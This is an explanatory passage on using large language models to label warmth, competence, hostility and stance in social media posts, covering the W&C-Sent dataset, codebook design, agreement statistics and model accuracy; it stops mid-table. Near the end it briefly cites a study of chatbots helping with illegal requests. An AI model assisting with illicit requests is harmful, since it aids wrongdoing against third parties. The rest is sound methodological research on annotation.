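# Using large language models to label stereotypes and attitudes in text: agreement with people, sensitivity to the prompt, and bias

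## What is being labelled, and what a model annotator does

Text annotation means reading passages one at a time and labelling them according to written rules. Social scientists annotate posts, news reports and interviews to study how people talk about immigrants, politicians or old people. Online platforms do it to find abuse. Paid human readers used to supply most of these labels, but researchers now often use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model can follow written instructions, such as a request to rate how trustworthy a post makes a senator appear.

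The target is the person or group that a label describes. A model can label a target the same way on every run and still differ from how people would label it. Its labels can also match people's on average but be harsher for one group than for another. These failures need different tests, and each test requires first deciding what the label should measure.

### Warmth and competence

Much of this work takes its labels from the stereotype content model, a social psychology theory that Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues set out in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002). They argued that people who meet a stranger or another group want to know what the other intends towards them and whether the other can carry it out. Perceived good intent is warmth, and perceived ability is competence. Since a group can seem high on one and low on the other, the theory predicts four combinations, each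 with its own typical emotion. Earlier psychologists, following Gordon Allport, had mostly treated prejudice as a uniform antipathy towards an out-group, a group the perceiver does not belong to. The examples below are from Fiske and colleagues and describe American stereotypes of the time.

| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| **High warmth** | Pity (elderly people, disabled people, housewives) | Admiration (one's own group, close allies) |
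| **Low warmth** | Contempt (welfare recipients, poor people) | Envy (Asians, Jews, rich people, feminists) |

In the first full study, 73 students and 38 other adults in Massachusetts rated 23 groups on five-point scales. The warmth score combined four traits (tolerant, warm, good-natured, sincere), and the competence score combined five (competent, confident, independent, competitive, intelligent). The groups varied on both dimensions. Across nine samples, many stereotypes were high on one dimension and low on the other. Groups that seemed to have high status also seemed competent, and groups that seemed to compete with others seemed cold.

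The mixed cases matter most for labelling text, because praise on one dimension often comes with disrespect on the other. A post that calls elderly people sweet but hopeless might score near zero on a single scale from bad to good, like a post that does not evaluate them at all.

Later research, such as Abele and colleagues (2016), split warmth into moral traits such as honesty and fairness and sociable ones such as friendliness, and many annotation schemes now score trust and sociability separately. The overall warmth score can depend on how a researcher combines the two. A charming swindler, for example, might score +2 for sociability and −3 for trust. *Words of Warmth* (Mohammad, 2025), a collection of ratings for single words, uses whichever score is further from zero, which would give the swindler a warmth of −3. A plain average would give −0.5.

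Competence also covers more than skill. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026), which introduced a set of human-rated posts called W&C-Sent, defines it as ability together with power, dominance, control and influence, regardless of what they are used for. The paper's list of high-competence words includes "hitman" and "viper". One post in the data likens Donald Trump to Hitler, and its combined human ratings are −3 for trust, −3 for sociability and +2 for competence.

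### Hostility, stance and sentiment

Three other labels are closely related to these and are often used in their place. An invented post about a mayor shows how much the labels can differ: "Basement flooded again. Miserable week. Mayor Reyes would sell her own mother for a headline, but nobody else could have got the pumps running by midnight. She has my vote." A careful reader might label the post as follows, with Reyes as the target.

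| Label | What it records | Value for this post |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Honesty and good intent that the writer ascribes to Reyes | −2, moderate distrust |
| Sociability | Friendliness and helpfulness that the writer ascribes to her | 0, or +1 if the pumps count as help |
| Competence | Ability and control that the writer ascribes to her | +3, high |
| Hostility | Dislike, contempt or a wish to harm her | Low: one jibe, no wish to harm |
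| Stance | Whether the writer is for or against her | In favour |
| Sentiment | Emotional tone of the whole post, whatever it is about | Negative on balance |

Hate speech is a narrower category than hostility. It usually has to target a protected group, such as a religious or ethnic group, so even a savage attack on Reyes over her record as mayor would normally not count as hate speech.

Every label except sentiment depends on the choice of target. Ayesh and colleagues give the example of a post demanding that Obama leave the White House and Trump enter it. An earlier dataset had labelled its stance as in favour of Trump. With Obama as the target, the post's labels were moderate distrust, slight unsociability and moderate incompetence.

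In ordinary political posts, stance and sentiment labels tend to correlate with human ratings of trust, sociability and competence. Ayesh and colleagues compared the ratings with existing labels for 854 pairs of post and target. Stance had a rank correlation of 0.71 with trust, 0.69 with sociability and 0.61 with competence, and the figures for sentiment were similar. Stance might therefore be enough for a researcher who wants only a rough average. But a correlation of 0.61 leaves more than 60% of the variation in competence ranks unexplained, and posts against a target averaged −1.4 on trust but only −0.5 on competence. People who oppose a politician often grant that the politician is effective, which a stance label doesn't record.

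### Whose judgement the label records

An annotator can answer three different questions about the mayor post. The first is what the writer expresses about Reyes, which is distrust along with respect for her ability. The second is how a typical reader would come to see her, which is perhaps more kindly than the writer does, since the jibe is an obvious exaggeration and the working pumps are a fact. The third is what the annotator already believed about Reyes, mayors or women in office before reading the post.

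Published measures of warmth differ in whose judgement they record and who is being judged. Ayesh and colleagues ask raters to judge the trust that the author "seems to express" and to set aside their own views of the politician or group. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2021), in *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method*, had two coders read obituaries and report how sociable they believed the dead person to be, which is a reader's perception. Guenoun and Zlatev's software package, *Warmth and Competence Detectors*, estimates how warm or competent other people find the author of a self-description, so the writer and the target are the same person. Fiske and colleagues gave their participants no text. They asked how American society views each group, told participants that personal beliefs were of no interest, and warned against confusing the warmth people attribute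 to a target with the warmth they feel towards it. All four procedures produce a score called warmth, but there is little reason to expect the scores to be interchangeable.

Even one set of instructions can combine two of the questions. Ayesh and colleagues ask the language model for the author's view, but they also tell it to choose the meaning that the general population would agree with. This is a sensible way to resolve an ambiguous post, but if most readers miss the writer's irony, the two instructions require different labels.

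Inherited bias means that the annotator's belief about the target leaks into an answer that should concern only the writer or the reader. The risk is greatest when the text gives little evidence for a label. One example in Ayesh and colleagues' guidelines is a post complaining that the United States does not guarantee paid maternity leave. The target is women, and the correct score is 0 on every dimension, because the writer is discussing a policy and ascribes no traits to anyone. Fiske and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated women in general favourably, chiefly on warm qualities. An annotator with that belief could easily enter +1 for sociability. Over thousands of posts, such errors would add up to a finding that the public writes warmly about women. Agreement among annotators would not expose the problem, since people who share a stereotype make the same mistake. A language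 model can make this error without holding opinions in the human sense, because associations from its training text, which researchers have documented in many models, can shift its labels.

### Word lists and trained classifiers

Before language models became common, researchers usually used a word list, or lexicon. A program looks up each word of a text in the list and adds or averages the scores. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske started with words from the research literature, such as "friendly", "sincere" and "intelligent", and expanded the lists with WordNet, a database that links words to their synonyms and opposites. The longer lists covered over 80% of the words that Americans used when describing social groups, compared with 20% for the words taken straight from the literature. On 500 obituaries, the resulting scores correlated with human coders' ratings at 0.34 for sociability, 0.26 for morality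 and 0.39 for ability. The scores are therefore related to human ratings, but they are weak evidence about any single text.

Automatic expansion can introduce errors because near-synonyms can differ in warmth, as "skinny" and "slender" do. According to Mohammad, *How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2024) found the expanded list ineffective at capturing warmth and competence. Mohammad instead had people rate over 26,000 words directly for trust and for sociability, on a scale from −3 to +3. When Mohammad repeatedly divided the ratings at random into two halves, the scores from the halves correlated at 0.94 or higher. A second version of the lexicon adds about 16,000 multi-word expressions.

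A lexicon can misread a sentence even when its scores for individual words are reliable. "Mother" is among Ayesh and colleagues' examples of high-trust words, so in the mayor post it would count in Reyes's favour, although the writer uses it to call her treacherous. "Miserable" would count against her, although it describes the week. Counting words does not identify whom or what each word describes, and it cannot detect sarcasm. Some of these errors cancel out in a large collection, and Ayesh and colleagues still consider lexicons useful for broad trends. The errors do not cancel out if, say, a study compares attitudes to politicians and nurses, and people are more sarcastic about politicians.

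Later tools learned from examples or from patterns of word use. *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* (2021) placed text on a warm–cold and a competent–incompetent axis using word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together. Guenoun and Zlatev used regression models trained on measurable features of the text. Other researchers fine-tune a smaller language model such as BERT, adjusting it on texts that people have already labelled. The model reads words in context and can take the target as a second input, so it avoids the worst faults of a word list. But each new concept requires a new set of labelled texts and someone with the skill to train the model. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models*, which compares these types of method, identifies these as the two requirements that large language models reduce most.

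### One annotation call

A call is one request to a model and its reply. Ayesh and colleagues published their requests in full, and the mayor post can stand in for one of theirs.

The request opens with a system message, which holds general instructions for every item. In it, the researchers told the model to act as a language analyst and sociologist and not to add information absent from the text. They also explained sarcasm, irony and hyperbole, because models in pilot runs had taken sarcastic posts literally. The codebook comes next, with the written definitions and rules that an annotator, human or model, must apply. For trust, it defines the high and low ends and gives a few words associated with each. Each call covers one dimension, so labelling the mayor post for trust, sociability and competence takes three calls.

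The request next lists seven labels, from "high distrust" through a neutral option to "high trust", then gives the post and the target's name. It ends with a reminder to rate only Reyes, even if the writer is mainly talking about someone else.

The model answers in JSON, a plain-text format with named fields, and the field for the reason comes before the field for the label. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so the reason can affect the label only if it comes first. In either order, the reason is not a dependable record of how the model arrived at its answer.

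A short script finds the label field in the reply and turns "moderate distrust" into −2. Some replies will fail at this step, since the model may make up a label such as "mixed trust", break the format, or decline to rate an abusive post. Researchers need a rule for these cases before they start. If refusals cluster on the most hostile posts, dropping those posts makes the collection look milder than it is.

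Two further settings govern chance. At each step the model gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. Suppose each label is a single token and, at T = 1, the model labels the mayor post "moderate distrust" with probability 0.6 and "high distrust" with probability 0.4. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31, and as T approaches 0 the model picks "moderate distrust" almost every time.

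The other setting is the number of repeated runs. The researcher sends the same request several times and averages the answers or takes the most common one. With T at 1, the spread of answers would show that the post was a close call between −2 and −3. With T near 0, nearly all the runs would agree, so the researcher would not see that the call was close. Repetition measures only stability, since a model that misses the exaggeration in the jibe about Reyes's mother can return the same wrong label twenty times.

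The request described so far is zero-shot: it contains rules but no labelled examples. A few-shot request adds a handful of examples, which the model can use without further training. Ayesh and colleagues supplied eight or nine examples with the seven-label scale and five with a three-label version. Each example gave a target, a post, the correct label and usually a short rationale. Examples can clarify boundaries that definitions leave vague, such as the one between moderate and high distrust. In their trust prompt, a post about a candidate who seems to have promised opposite things to different people is labelled −2, and a post that openly accuses a candidate of hiding information and lying is labelled −3.

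## Writing the codebook and collecting human labels

If a model's competence labels match a human rater's only slightly better than chance, the model may be bad at the task, or people may disagree on it too. To tell which, at least two people need to label the same posts independently.

Human agreement varies widely with the concept being labelled. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) rebuilt yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, and each independently labelled 100 texts per study. They nearly always agreed on whether a campaign message attacked an opponent (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), but they agreed no better than chance on whether a parliamentary speech used emotive language (−0.02). One problem was that the codebook did not specify whether routine parliamentary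 thanks and praise count as emotive, so there is no stable human label for such texts to compare with a model's.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items that two coders label identically. If two coders read the same 100 posts and each marks 10 as hostile, but only five posts are marked by both, their raw agreement is 90%.

| | Coder B: hostile | Coder B: not hostile | Total |
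|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: hostile** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Coder A: not hostile** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 posts, so raw agreement is 90%. But two coders who each picked 10 posts at random would agree on about 82%, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that the coders could have gained over it:

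κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A third coder who marked nothing as hostile would also have 90% raw agreement with either of the first two, but a kappa of 0. If each coder had marked 50 posts as hostile, 90% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. So raw agreement is a poor guide when the label is rare, as hostility often is. Kappa also has a weakness, because it then depends on only a few posts. If coder B changed one label to match coder A's, kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.52.

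Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and to ordered scales:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how much different raters' labels for the same post differ, and expected disagreement is how much labels drawn at random from the whole collection differ. For the two coders above, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. On a numerical scale, a researcher can measure disagreement as the squared distance between two scores, so that a difference between −3 and +3 counts 36 times as much as one between −3 and −2. The denominator, expected disagreement, is small when the labels vary little, so alpha can be low for a collection of very similar posts even if the raters were careful. In four of the 14 studies that Nakamura and colleagues rebuilt, few texts had a positive label, and alpha was below 0.45 although raw agreement exceeded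 85%.

Split-half reliability measures how consistent average scores are. The researcher randomly divides each post's raters into two groups, averages the ratings within each group, and correlates the two sets of averages across all posts. The researcher repeats this with many random splits and reports the average correlation.

### The human ratings in W&C-Sent

Several earlier examples came from W&C-Sent, a collection of human-rated posts. About 90% of its text comes from a 2016 dataset of social media posts that people had labelled for stance on Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, atheism, feminism, climate change and abortion. A topic such as abortion has no warmth or competence, so Ayesh and colleagues kept posts on such topics only if they referred to people, and assigned each a human target by hand, such as "women" for posts about abortion. The remaining posts came from a keyword search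 of a second, much larger collection.

The result was 1,633 sentence-target pairs. The seven targets are Clinton (617 pairs), Trump (409), women (313), Barack Obama (113), religious people (105), environmentalists (40) and nonreligious people (36). The last two have too few pairs for much separate analysis.

The researchers recruited 210 fluent English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Between four and seven people rated each pair on each dimension, on a scale from −3 to +3, and the published score is the mean of their ratings. Mostly different people rated trust, sociability and competence.

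Some items were attention checks that told raters which number to enter. The researchers also mixed in posts from a set of 229 that they had labelled themselves and considered unambiguous. If a rater got more than 20% of these wrong, the researchers reviewed that rater's work and usually discarded it. This removes careless raters but can also remove attentive ones who read the posts differently from the researchers, so the published agreement may be somewhat higher than it would be among all attentive readers.

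| | Trust | Sociability | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Split-half reliability | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The second row is higher because alpha describes individual ratings, while split-half reliability describes averages, in which some of the raters' individual errors cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the size of the gain. If R₁ is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of k ratings is

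Rₖ = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

Half a panel in W&C-Sent is usually two or three people. For competence, where alpha is 0.30, the formula gives 0.46 for two raters and 0.56 for three, and the observed value is 0.56. For trust, it gives 0.75 and 0.82, and the observed value is 0.76. The formula strictly applies to the intraclass correlation, a related statistic, but it accounts well for the gap between the rows.

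Averaging ratings from a larger panel increases reliability more. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, had people rate the similarity of 353 word pairs, with two separate sets of 13 ratings for each pair. Reliability was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. They recommend reporting both figures, because the single-rating figure describes the labelling process and the averaged figure describes the data that researchers use. With a large panel, the averaged figure can be high even when the codebook is vague, so reporting it alone can hide that problem.

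The same arithmetic matters when judging a model. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how users evaluate language models, treats human agreement as the practical ceiling for an automated scorer on a subjective task. But it measures human agreement between pairs of individuals and compares the model with the consensus of three, which is less noisy and so easier to match. If individual raters correlate at 0.50 with each other, a fourth, equally reliable rater should correlate at about 0.61 with the average of the three. A fair comparison tests the model and a human rater against the same average, with that rater's own scores excluded from it.

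Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1 with the human scores, because those scores are noisy. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the split-half figures gives a reliability of about 0.86 for the full-panel trust scores and 0.72 for competence. The highest correlation we can expect from a model is the square root of the reliability, about 0.93 for trust and 0.85 for competence.

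Agreement also varied by target. Alpha for trust was 0.67 for posts about Trump, 0.61 for Clinton and 0.50 for Obama. For women, religious people, nonreligious people and environmentalists, alpha was at most 0.41 on every dimension and sometimes below 0.30. Ayesh and colleagues suggest that raters share a clearer picture of a famous politician than of a large and varied group. The posts about groups may also have varied less in what they expressed, which alone would lower alpha. Either way, the human scores are a weaker standard for the groups than for the politicians, which matters because stereotype research is mostly about groups.

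The codebook probably accounts for part of the low agreement on competence. One of its worked examples is a joke that compares a cat's stubbornness to Trump's. The guidelines score it −1 for competence, but add that 0 is equally defensible and leave the choice to the rater. In another example, a writer complains that women "suck" after a stepsister leaves her boyfriend. The guidelines score it −2 for competence, but add that the post may not address women's competence. Including these caveats is honest, but it means that careful raters can reach different scores.

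High reliability does not show that raters measured the intended quality. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) examined 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five paid online workers had scored on the same qualities. For coherence, the average scores of both panels were reliable (0.79 for the experts, 0.83 for the workers), but the two panels' averages correlated at only 0.04. A language model's coherence scores correlated at 0.57 with the experts' and 0.03 with the workers'. The panels had followed different procedures, Narayanan could not identify why their scores diverged, and the task was far from labeling stereotypes. Still, a correlation between a model and "humans" means little unless the researcher reports which humans, what instructions they had, and what evidence there is that they rated the right thing.

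### Warmth, competence or general approval

In W&C-Sent, trust and sociability scores have a rank correlation of 0.79, sociability and competence 0.68, and trust and competence 0.67. Their correlations with stance, given earlier, are of similar size. Writers who dislike a politician may describe that politician as both dishonest and incompetent. Alternatively, raters may form one good or bad impression and score every dimension to match, which psychologists call a halo effect.

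The correlations alone cannot separate these explanations. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of models that grade essays, defines halo as correlation among one rater's sub-scores beyond what real differences between the essays explain. The largely separate panels in W&C-Sent mostly prevent one person's impression of a post from spreading from the trust score to the competence score, but every panel could still be answering the same easier question of whether the writer likes the target.

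Random disagreement among raters also makes the dimensions look more distinct than they are. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities roughly estimates what it would be without that noise. The estimate is about 0.94 for trust and sociability and 0.85 for trust and competence. Scoring trust and sociability separately therefore adds very little on average in this collection, while competence varies somewhat independently of trust.

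Some overlap between warmth and approval is unavoidable. *Relations of social cognition with affective states*, a study of word ratings, notes that people like those they judge to be warm. The definition of competence doesn't require approval, so competence labels are better for detecting a halo effect.

Psychology doesn't provide a standard correlation between warmth and competence either. *Too old to telework?*, a study of age and gender bias in hiring, found that ratings of the two rose together and suggested a halo effect as a possible explanation. The relation can reverse when people compare two groups of different status. *Expected Hierarchical Integration Reduces Perceptions of a Low Status Group* describes earlier research in which both French and Belgian participants associated the French with high competence and low warmth, and Belgians with the opposite. A collection full of such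 comparisons should produce a weaker correlation than one full of election posts, or even a negative one.

The most direct check on a set of labels is to look at posts where approval and competence diverge. W&C-Sent has 159 pairs, about a tenth of the total, whose average scores have different signs on different dimensions. One post, which calls Clinton "a lying, conniving, murderous, cheat", scores −3 for trust, −3 for sociability and +1 for competence. A worked example in the guidelines, which accuses Clinton of hiding emails and lying, scores −3 for trust but +2 for competence, because concealment takes planning and control. A model that recorded only approval would get the competence score wrong in both cases. It could still correlate fairly well with human ratings over the whole collection, because mixed posts are a minority.

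Researchers can also hold stance constant. Among posts that oppose the target, a valid competence label should still separate those that call the target weak from those that call it dangerous. Across the whole collection, a model's competence labels should match human competence ratings better than they match stance. Narayanan used a similar test on the news summaries to check whether a halo effect had caused the online workers to diverge from the experts. If it had, the workers' scores should have followed the experts' overall impression. The correlation was only 0.07, so a halo effect could not explain the gap.

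A stronger test uses texts written to vary one dimension at a time. *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) had language models write messages from imaginary users with specified traits, then paired messages that differed in warmth but not competence, or the reverse. For example, a message from someone "friendly and unintelligent" might be paired with one from someone "unapproachable and unintelligent". Four annotators judged which message seemed warmer or more competent. On the 60 pairs that all four rated, their agreement (alpha) was 0.71 for graded answers and 0.78 for the choice between messages. Their choices matched the intended trait with a kappa of 0.75 for warmth and 0.60 for competence.

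These figures are much higher than those for W&C-Sent, but the task was easier. The messages were designed to differ, and the annotators, all researchers in language technology, only had to compare two at a time. The results show that people can tell the dimensions apart when the text differs clearly on them. To test for a halo effect, a researcher could also ask for competence ratings on the pairs that differ only in warmth. If annotators consistently rated the friendlier message higher on competence, that would suggest that their approval of it was influencing the label.

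Asking about one dimension at a time may reduce halo. Halo fell by half when Sunkavalli had models score each aspect of an essay in a separate call, but this result was exploratory and limited to essays. The audit also found no convincing evidence that the models showed more halo than trained human graders.

### What a score of zero means

In W&C-Sent, 0 stands for "neutral, not applicable, not expressed", so a post that says a senator has average ability gets the same competence score as one that only announces when the senator will speak. A post can also get a 0 because raters disagree. Ayesh and colleagues found 251 cases in which raters were evenly divided between positive and negative labels, nearly half of them on competence. Reducing each set of ratings to one broad category by majority vote made all of these cases neutral.

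This matters when someone averages the scores. Suppose that 40 of 100 posts about one group describe its members as moderately incompetent (−2) and the other 60 say nothing about ability (0). The mean is −0.8. For a second group, 80 posts express the same view and 20 say nothing, so the mean is −1.6. The second score is twice as negative only because more posts mention ability, since those that do express the same opinion of both groups. Both the opinion and how often people express it may be of interest, but a single mean combines them.

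The remedy is to ask first whether the post expresses anything about the target's competence and then, only if it does, how much competence it ascribes. The researcher can then report separately how often writers mention competence and how much of it they ascribe. Keeping the individual ratings as well as the mean lets the researcher tell whether a mean of 0 reflects agreement among the raters or opposing ratings that averaged out.

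### Does a clearer codebook help?

Nakamura and colleagues tested this on one of their harder tasks, in which coders decided whether internal American documents from Cold War crises were mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. Three coders using the original codebook reached an alpha of about 0.27. One of the researchers then wrote a fuller version with clearer definitions, more explicit rules for inclusion and exclusion, and guidance on mixed cases. When the same three people relabelled the same 100 texts using it, alpha rose to 0.64.

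Most of the recent models among the 13 tested also agreed better with the human coders, and several reached agreement of 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the new version. The researchers suggest that weaker models may apply longer and more complex instructions less consistently. A codebook that helps people therefore still needs to be tested on the model that will use it.

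Practice may explain part of the human coders' gain, because they had seen the texts before and one of them had written the new rules. In an experiment with new people, the researchers randomly assigned 10 online workers to the old codebook and 12 to the new one, and all of them labelled the same 20 texts. Workers with the new codebook agreed more with one another, with an alpha of 0.36 compared with 0.05 for the old one. Their agreement with the three original coders was only slightly higher, at 66% compared with 60%, and that difference could be chance, so there is weaker evidence that the clearer rules brought workers closer to the researchers' reading.

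It is also hard to tell which change produced the result. The two codebooks printed in the paper's appendix have nearly the same definitions and rules, and the main visible addition is four worked examples, two military and two political. When the researchers switched parts of the prompt on and off across all 14 tasks, explicit classification rules were associated with the largest gain in agreement between models and people, about three percentage points.

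A coding rule can raise agreement while making the measure less valid. For example, a rule that any post containing the word "liar" scores −3 for trust would be easy to apply consistently, but it would mislabel jokes, denials and quotations. Nakamura and colleagues warn that coding every unclear case as "no" can have the same effect.

### What the codebook has to settle

The posts below are invented. The target of the last post is women, and the target of the others is Mayor Reyes, from an earlier example. Another study might reasonably choose different rules.

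| Problem | Example | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | "Superb planning, Mayor. Only three bridges shut this week." | Label the intended meaning if the post gives a sign of irony; otherwise read it literally |
| Quoted speech | "'Reyes is a crook,' says the man she beat by thirty points." | Count a quoted judgement only if the writer endorses it |
| Several targets | "Ortiz answers letters, unlike Reyes." | Label only Reyes, including what the comparison implies about her |
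| Missing information | "Reyes speaks at the library at six." | Enter "not expressed" and give no score |
| One member of a group | "My wife is the kindest person I know." | Score women as a group only if the writer generalises |

W&C-Sent settles some of these problems by limiting each score to the listed target, both in its guidelines for raters and in its model prompts. The rater guidelines have no specific rule for quoted speech or sarcasm, but the prompts do explain sarcasm. The people and the models therefore worked from slightly different codebooks, which complicates comparing their scores.

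For the last problem, W&C-Sent's rule is the opposite of the table's. In one of its worked examples, a husband's praise for his wife scores +3 for trust in women because the guidelines treat her as representative of the group. Under the table's rule, the post would have no score. If a collection contains many posts about wives, mothers and sisters, this choice could determine whether the public appears to write warmly about women.

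A hostility codebook should also specify whether criticism of someone's conduct ("Reyes wasted two million on a bridge") counts as hostility, or only contempt for the person ("Reyes is a parasite"). It needs rules for whether a politely worded wish for someone's death ranks above a string of insults, and for how to label swearing that is not aimed at the target. Quotation needs special care because people often repeat a slur to condemn it.

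Few researchers will foresee every such case. Nakamura and colleagues recommend labelling a small random sample by hand, studying the disagreements and revising the rules. The next step is to run several models on more texts and read the ones on which the models disagree, since people tend to disagree on these too. In a small check, five subject specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed most. Some of that disagreement will remain however the rules are rewritten.

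Once the rules are final, the researcher should measure agreement between coders working separately on posts that were not used to revise the rules. Coders who discuss hard cases beforehand may agree more, but they then share an understanding that the model is not given. The researcher should add anything they settle in discussion to the written codebook before measuring agreement.

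## How closely current models match people

Ayesh and colleagues ran six language models on W&C-Sent, a set of posts that people had already rated, and counted how often the models' labels matched people's. They set aside a fifth of the collection, about 327 sentence-target pairs, as a test set. For each pair and each dimension, the model had to choose one of the seven labels.

### Exact and near matches on W&C-Sent

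The table compares the zero-shot results of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2, with two baselines. The first is BERTweet, a small language model built for tweets, which the researchers fine-tuned on a separate three-fifths of the collection. The second is a constant guess, which gives every post the most common label.

| | Trust: exact | Trust: within one | Sociability: exact | Sociability: within one | Competence: exact | Competence: within one |
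|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuned BERTweet | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Constant guess | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

The models look poor on exact matches. No model that Ayesh and colleagues tested reached 0.50 on any dimension, and GPT-5.2 did barely better on competence than always guessing the same rating. GPT-4o looks good when ratings within one point count as matches, at least for trust and sociability.

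Exact accuracy is a harsh measure because, if the human score is −3, it counts a label of −2 as just as wrong as +3. A change in one rating can also change the human label, which is the mean of a few ratings rounded to the nearest label. If five people give a post −1, −1, −1, −2 and −2, the mean is −1.4 and the label is −1. If one of them had chosen −2 instead of −1, the mean would be −1.6 and the label −2. All the raters of a post chose the same number in only 3% of cases, so a single person would often miss the panel's label too. The published comparison doesn't include a human rater's accuracy, but anyone could calculate it from the individual ratings, which are public.

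Accuracy within one point is a lenient measure. For most posts, it counts three of the seven labels as correct, which is why the constant guess already scores 0.58 or more. A model's score is easier to interpret as the share of the gap between the constant guess and a perfect score that it closes. For trust, GPT-4o closes 79% of the gap on accuracy within one point, (0.91 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), but only 27% on exact matches. For competence, it closes 50% and 13%.

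The lenient measure also hides errors that consistently go in one direction. A model that rated every post one point too harshly would score close to 1, and so would a model that rated every neutral post as slightly warm. Researchers who plan to compare averages should therefore also report the mean of the model's score minus the human score.

With 327 pairs, an accuracy of around 0.4 has a margin of error of about five percentage points. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 are effectively tied on exact matches for trust, and BERTweet's small leads over GPT-4o on sociability and competence could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 trails GPT-4o by 13 points on sociability, which is too large a gap to be due to chance.

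BERTweet learned from about 980 rated pairs, so it could pick up the raters' habits, such as rarely using −3 and +3 for competence, while the zero-shot models had only written instructions. Some of its accuracy may come from favouring common labels. GPT-4o had a higher weighted F1, a measure that falls when a system does poorly on some labels, on all three dimensions (0.42 to 0.31 for trust, 0.40 to 0.34 for sociability and 0.31 to 0.24 for competence).

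Smaller language models did much worse. GPT-4o-mini gave the exact competence label for only 9% of pairs and came within one point for 37%, well below the constant guess. Three open-weight models each gave the exact competence label for 22% of pairs. GPT-5.2 scored no higher than GPT-4o on any of the six measures in the table, so a newer model is not always a better annotator. Models released since GPT-5.2 may still do better than these figures.

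### Checking a model before using it

Many researchers check a model on a few hundred of their own items, rather than on a public collection like W&C-Sent, and then use it to label the rest. The design of that check can make the model look better or worse than it is.

Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026), in *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*, used a model to identify six forms of hostility towards social groups in 2.86 million TikTok, Truth Social and Twitter/X posts about the 2024 American presidential election. Two trained annotators first labelled 100 posts for each form, and their average kappa was 0.643. The researchers then tested five open-weight models against the final human labels. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an average kappa of 0.588.

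In the table, precision is the share of posts the model flagged that people also flagged, and recall is the share of posts people flagged that the model also flagged.

| Form of hostility | Kappa between two people | Kappa, Qwen3-14B and final human labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanisation | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Boundary construction (marking a group as not "us") | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
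| Negative evaluation (contempt) | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Threat construction | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Action orientation (support for harmful treatment) | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Scapegoating | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

The two averages come from different sets of posts, so their similarity does not show that the model was almost as good as a person. The human figure describes the first sample, before the annotators had settled their disagreements. For the model's test, the researchers settled them, dropped the cases they could not settle, added posts that another model had flagged as hostile, and removed some of the surplus negatives. This made the mix of positive and negative cases more even, which lowered the agreement expected by chance from 73% to about 51%. The two people had given the same label 90.5% of the time, whereas the model matched the final label 79.7%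 of the time, so the model had about twice the mismatch rate despite the similar kappas.

Most of the model's errors were posts that it flagged as hostile and people did not. It flagged about 348 of the 600 test items, and people flagged 262. Precision in the full collection could be quite different, because hostile posts are much rarer there. Qwen3-14B labelled about 0.2% of posts as scapegoating and 2–3% as boundary construction. If 10 of every 1,000 posts contained hostility, and a model found nine of them but also flagged 1% of the other 990, about half of its positive labels would be wrong. Gerard and colleagues did not use the test set to estimate how common hostility is. They simulated labelling errors and found that the relationships between the six forms of hostility, the main subject of the study, remained.

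*Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether chatbots help with illegal requests, includes a check closer to the subject of stereotypes. The researchers examined how DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning portrayed the social group of the person asking. A second model rated that reasoning with the group's name masked, scoring sociability, morality, ability and assertiveness as −1, 0 or +1. The researchers then added the scores in pairs to measure warmth and competence.

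Two trained annotators labeled 300 pieces of reasoning and agreed with a kappa of 0.79. The researchers tested three models on only the pieces that both annotators labeled the same way.

| | Warmth accuracy | Competence accuracy |
|---|---|---|
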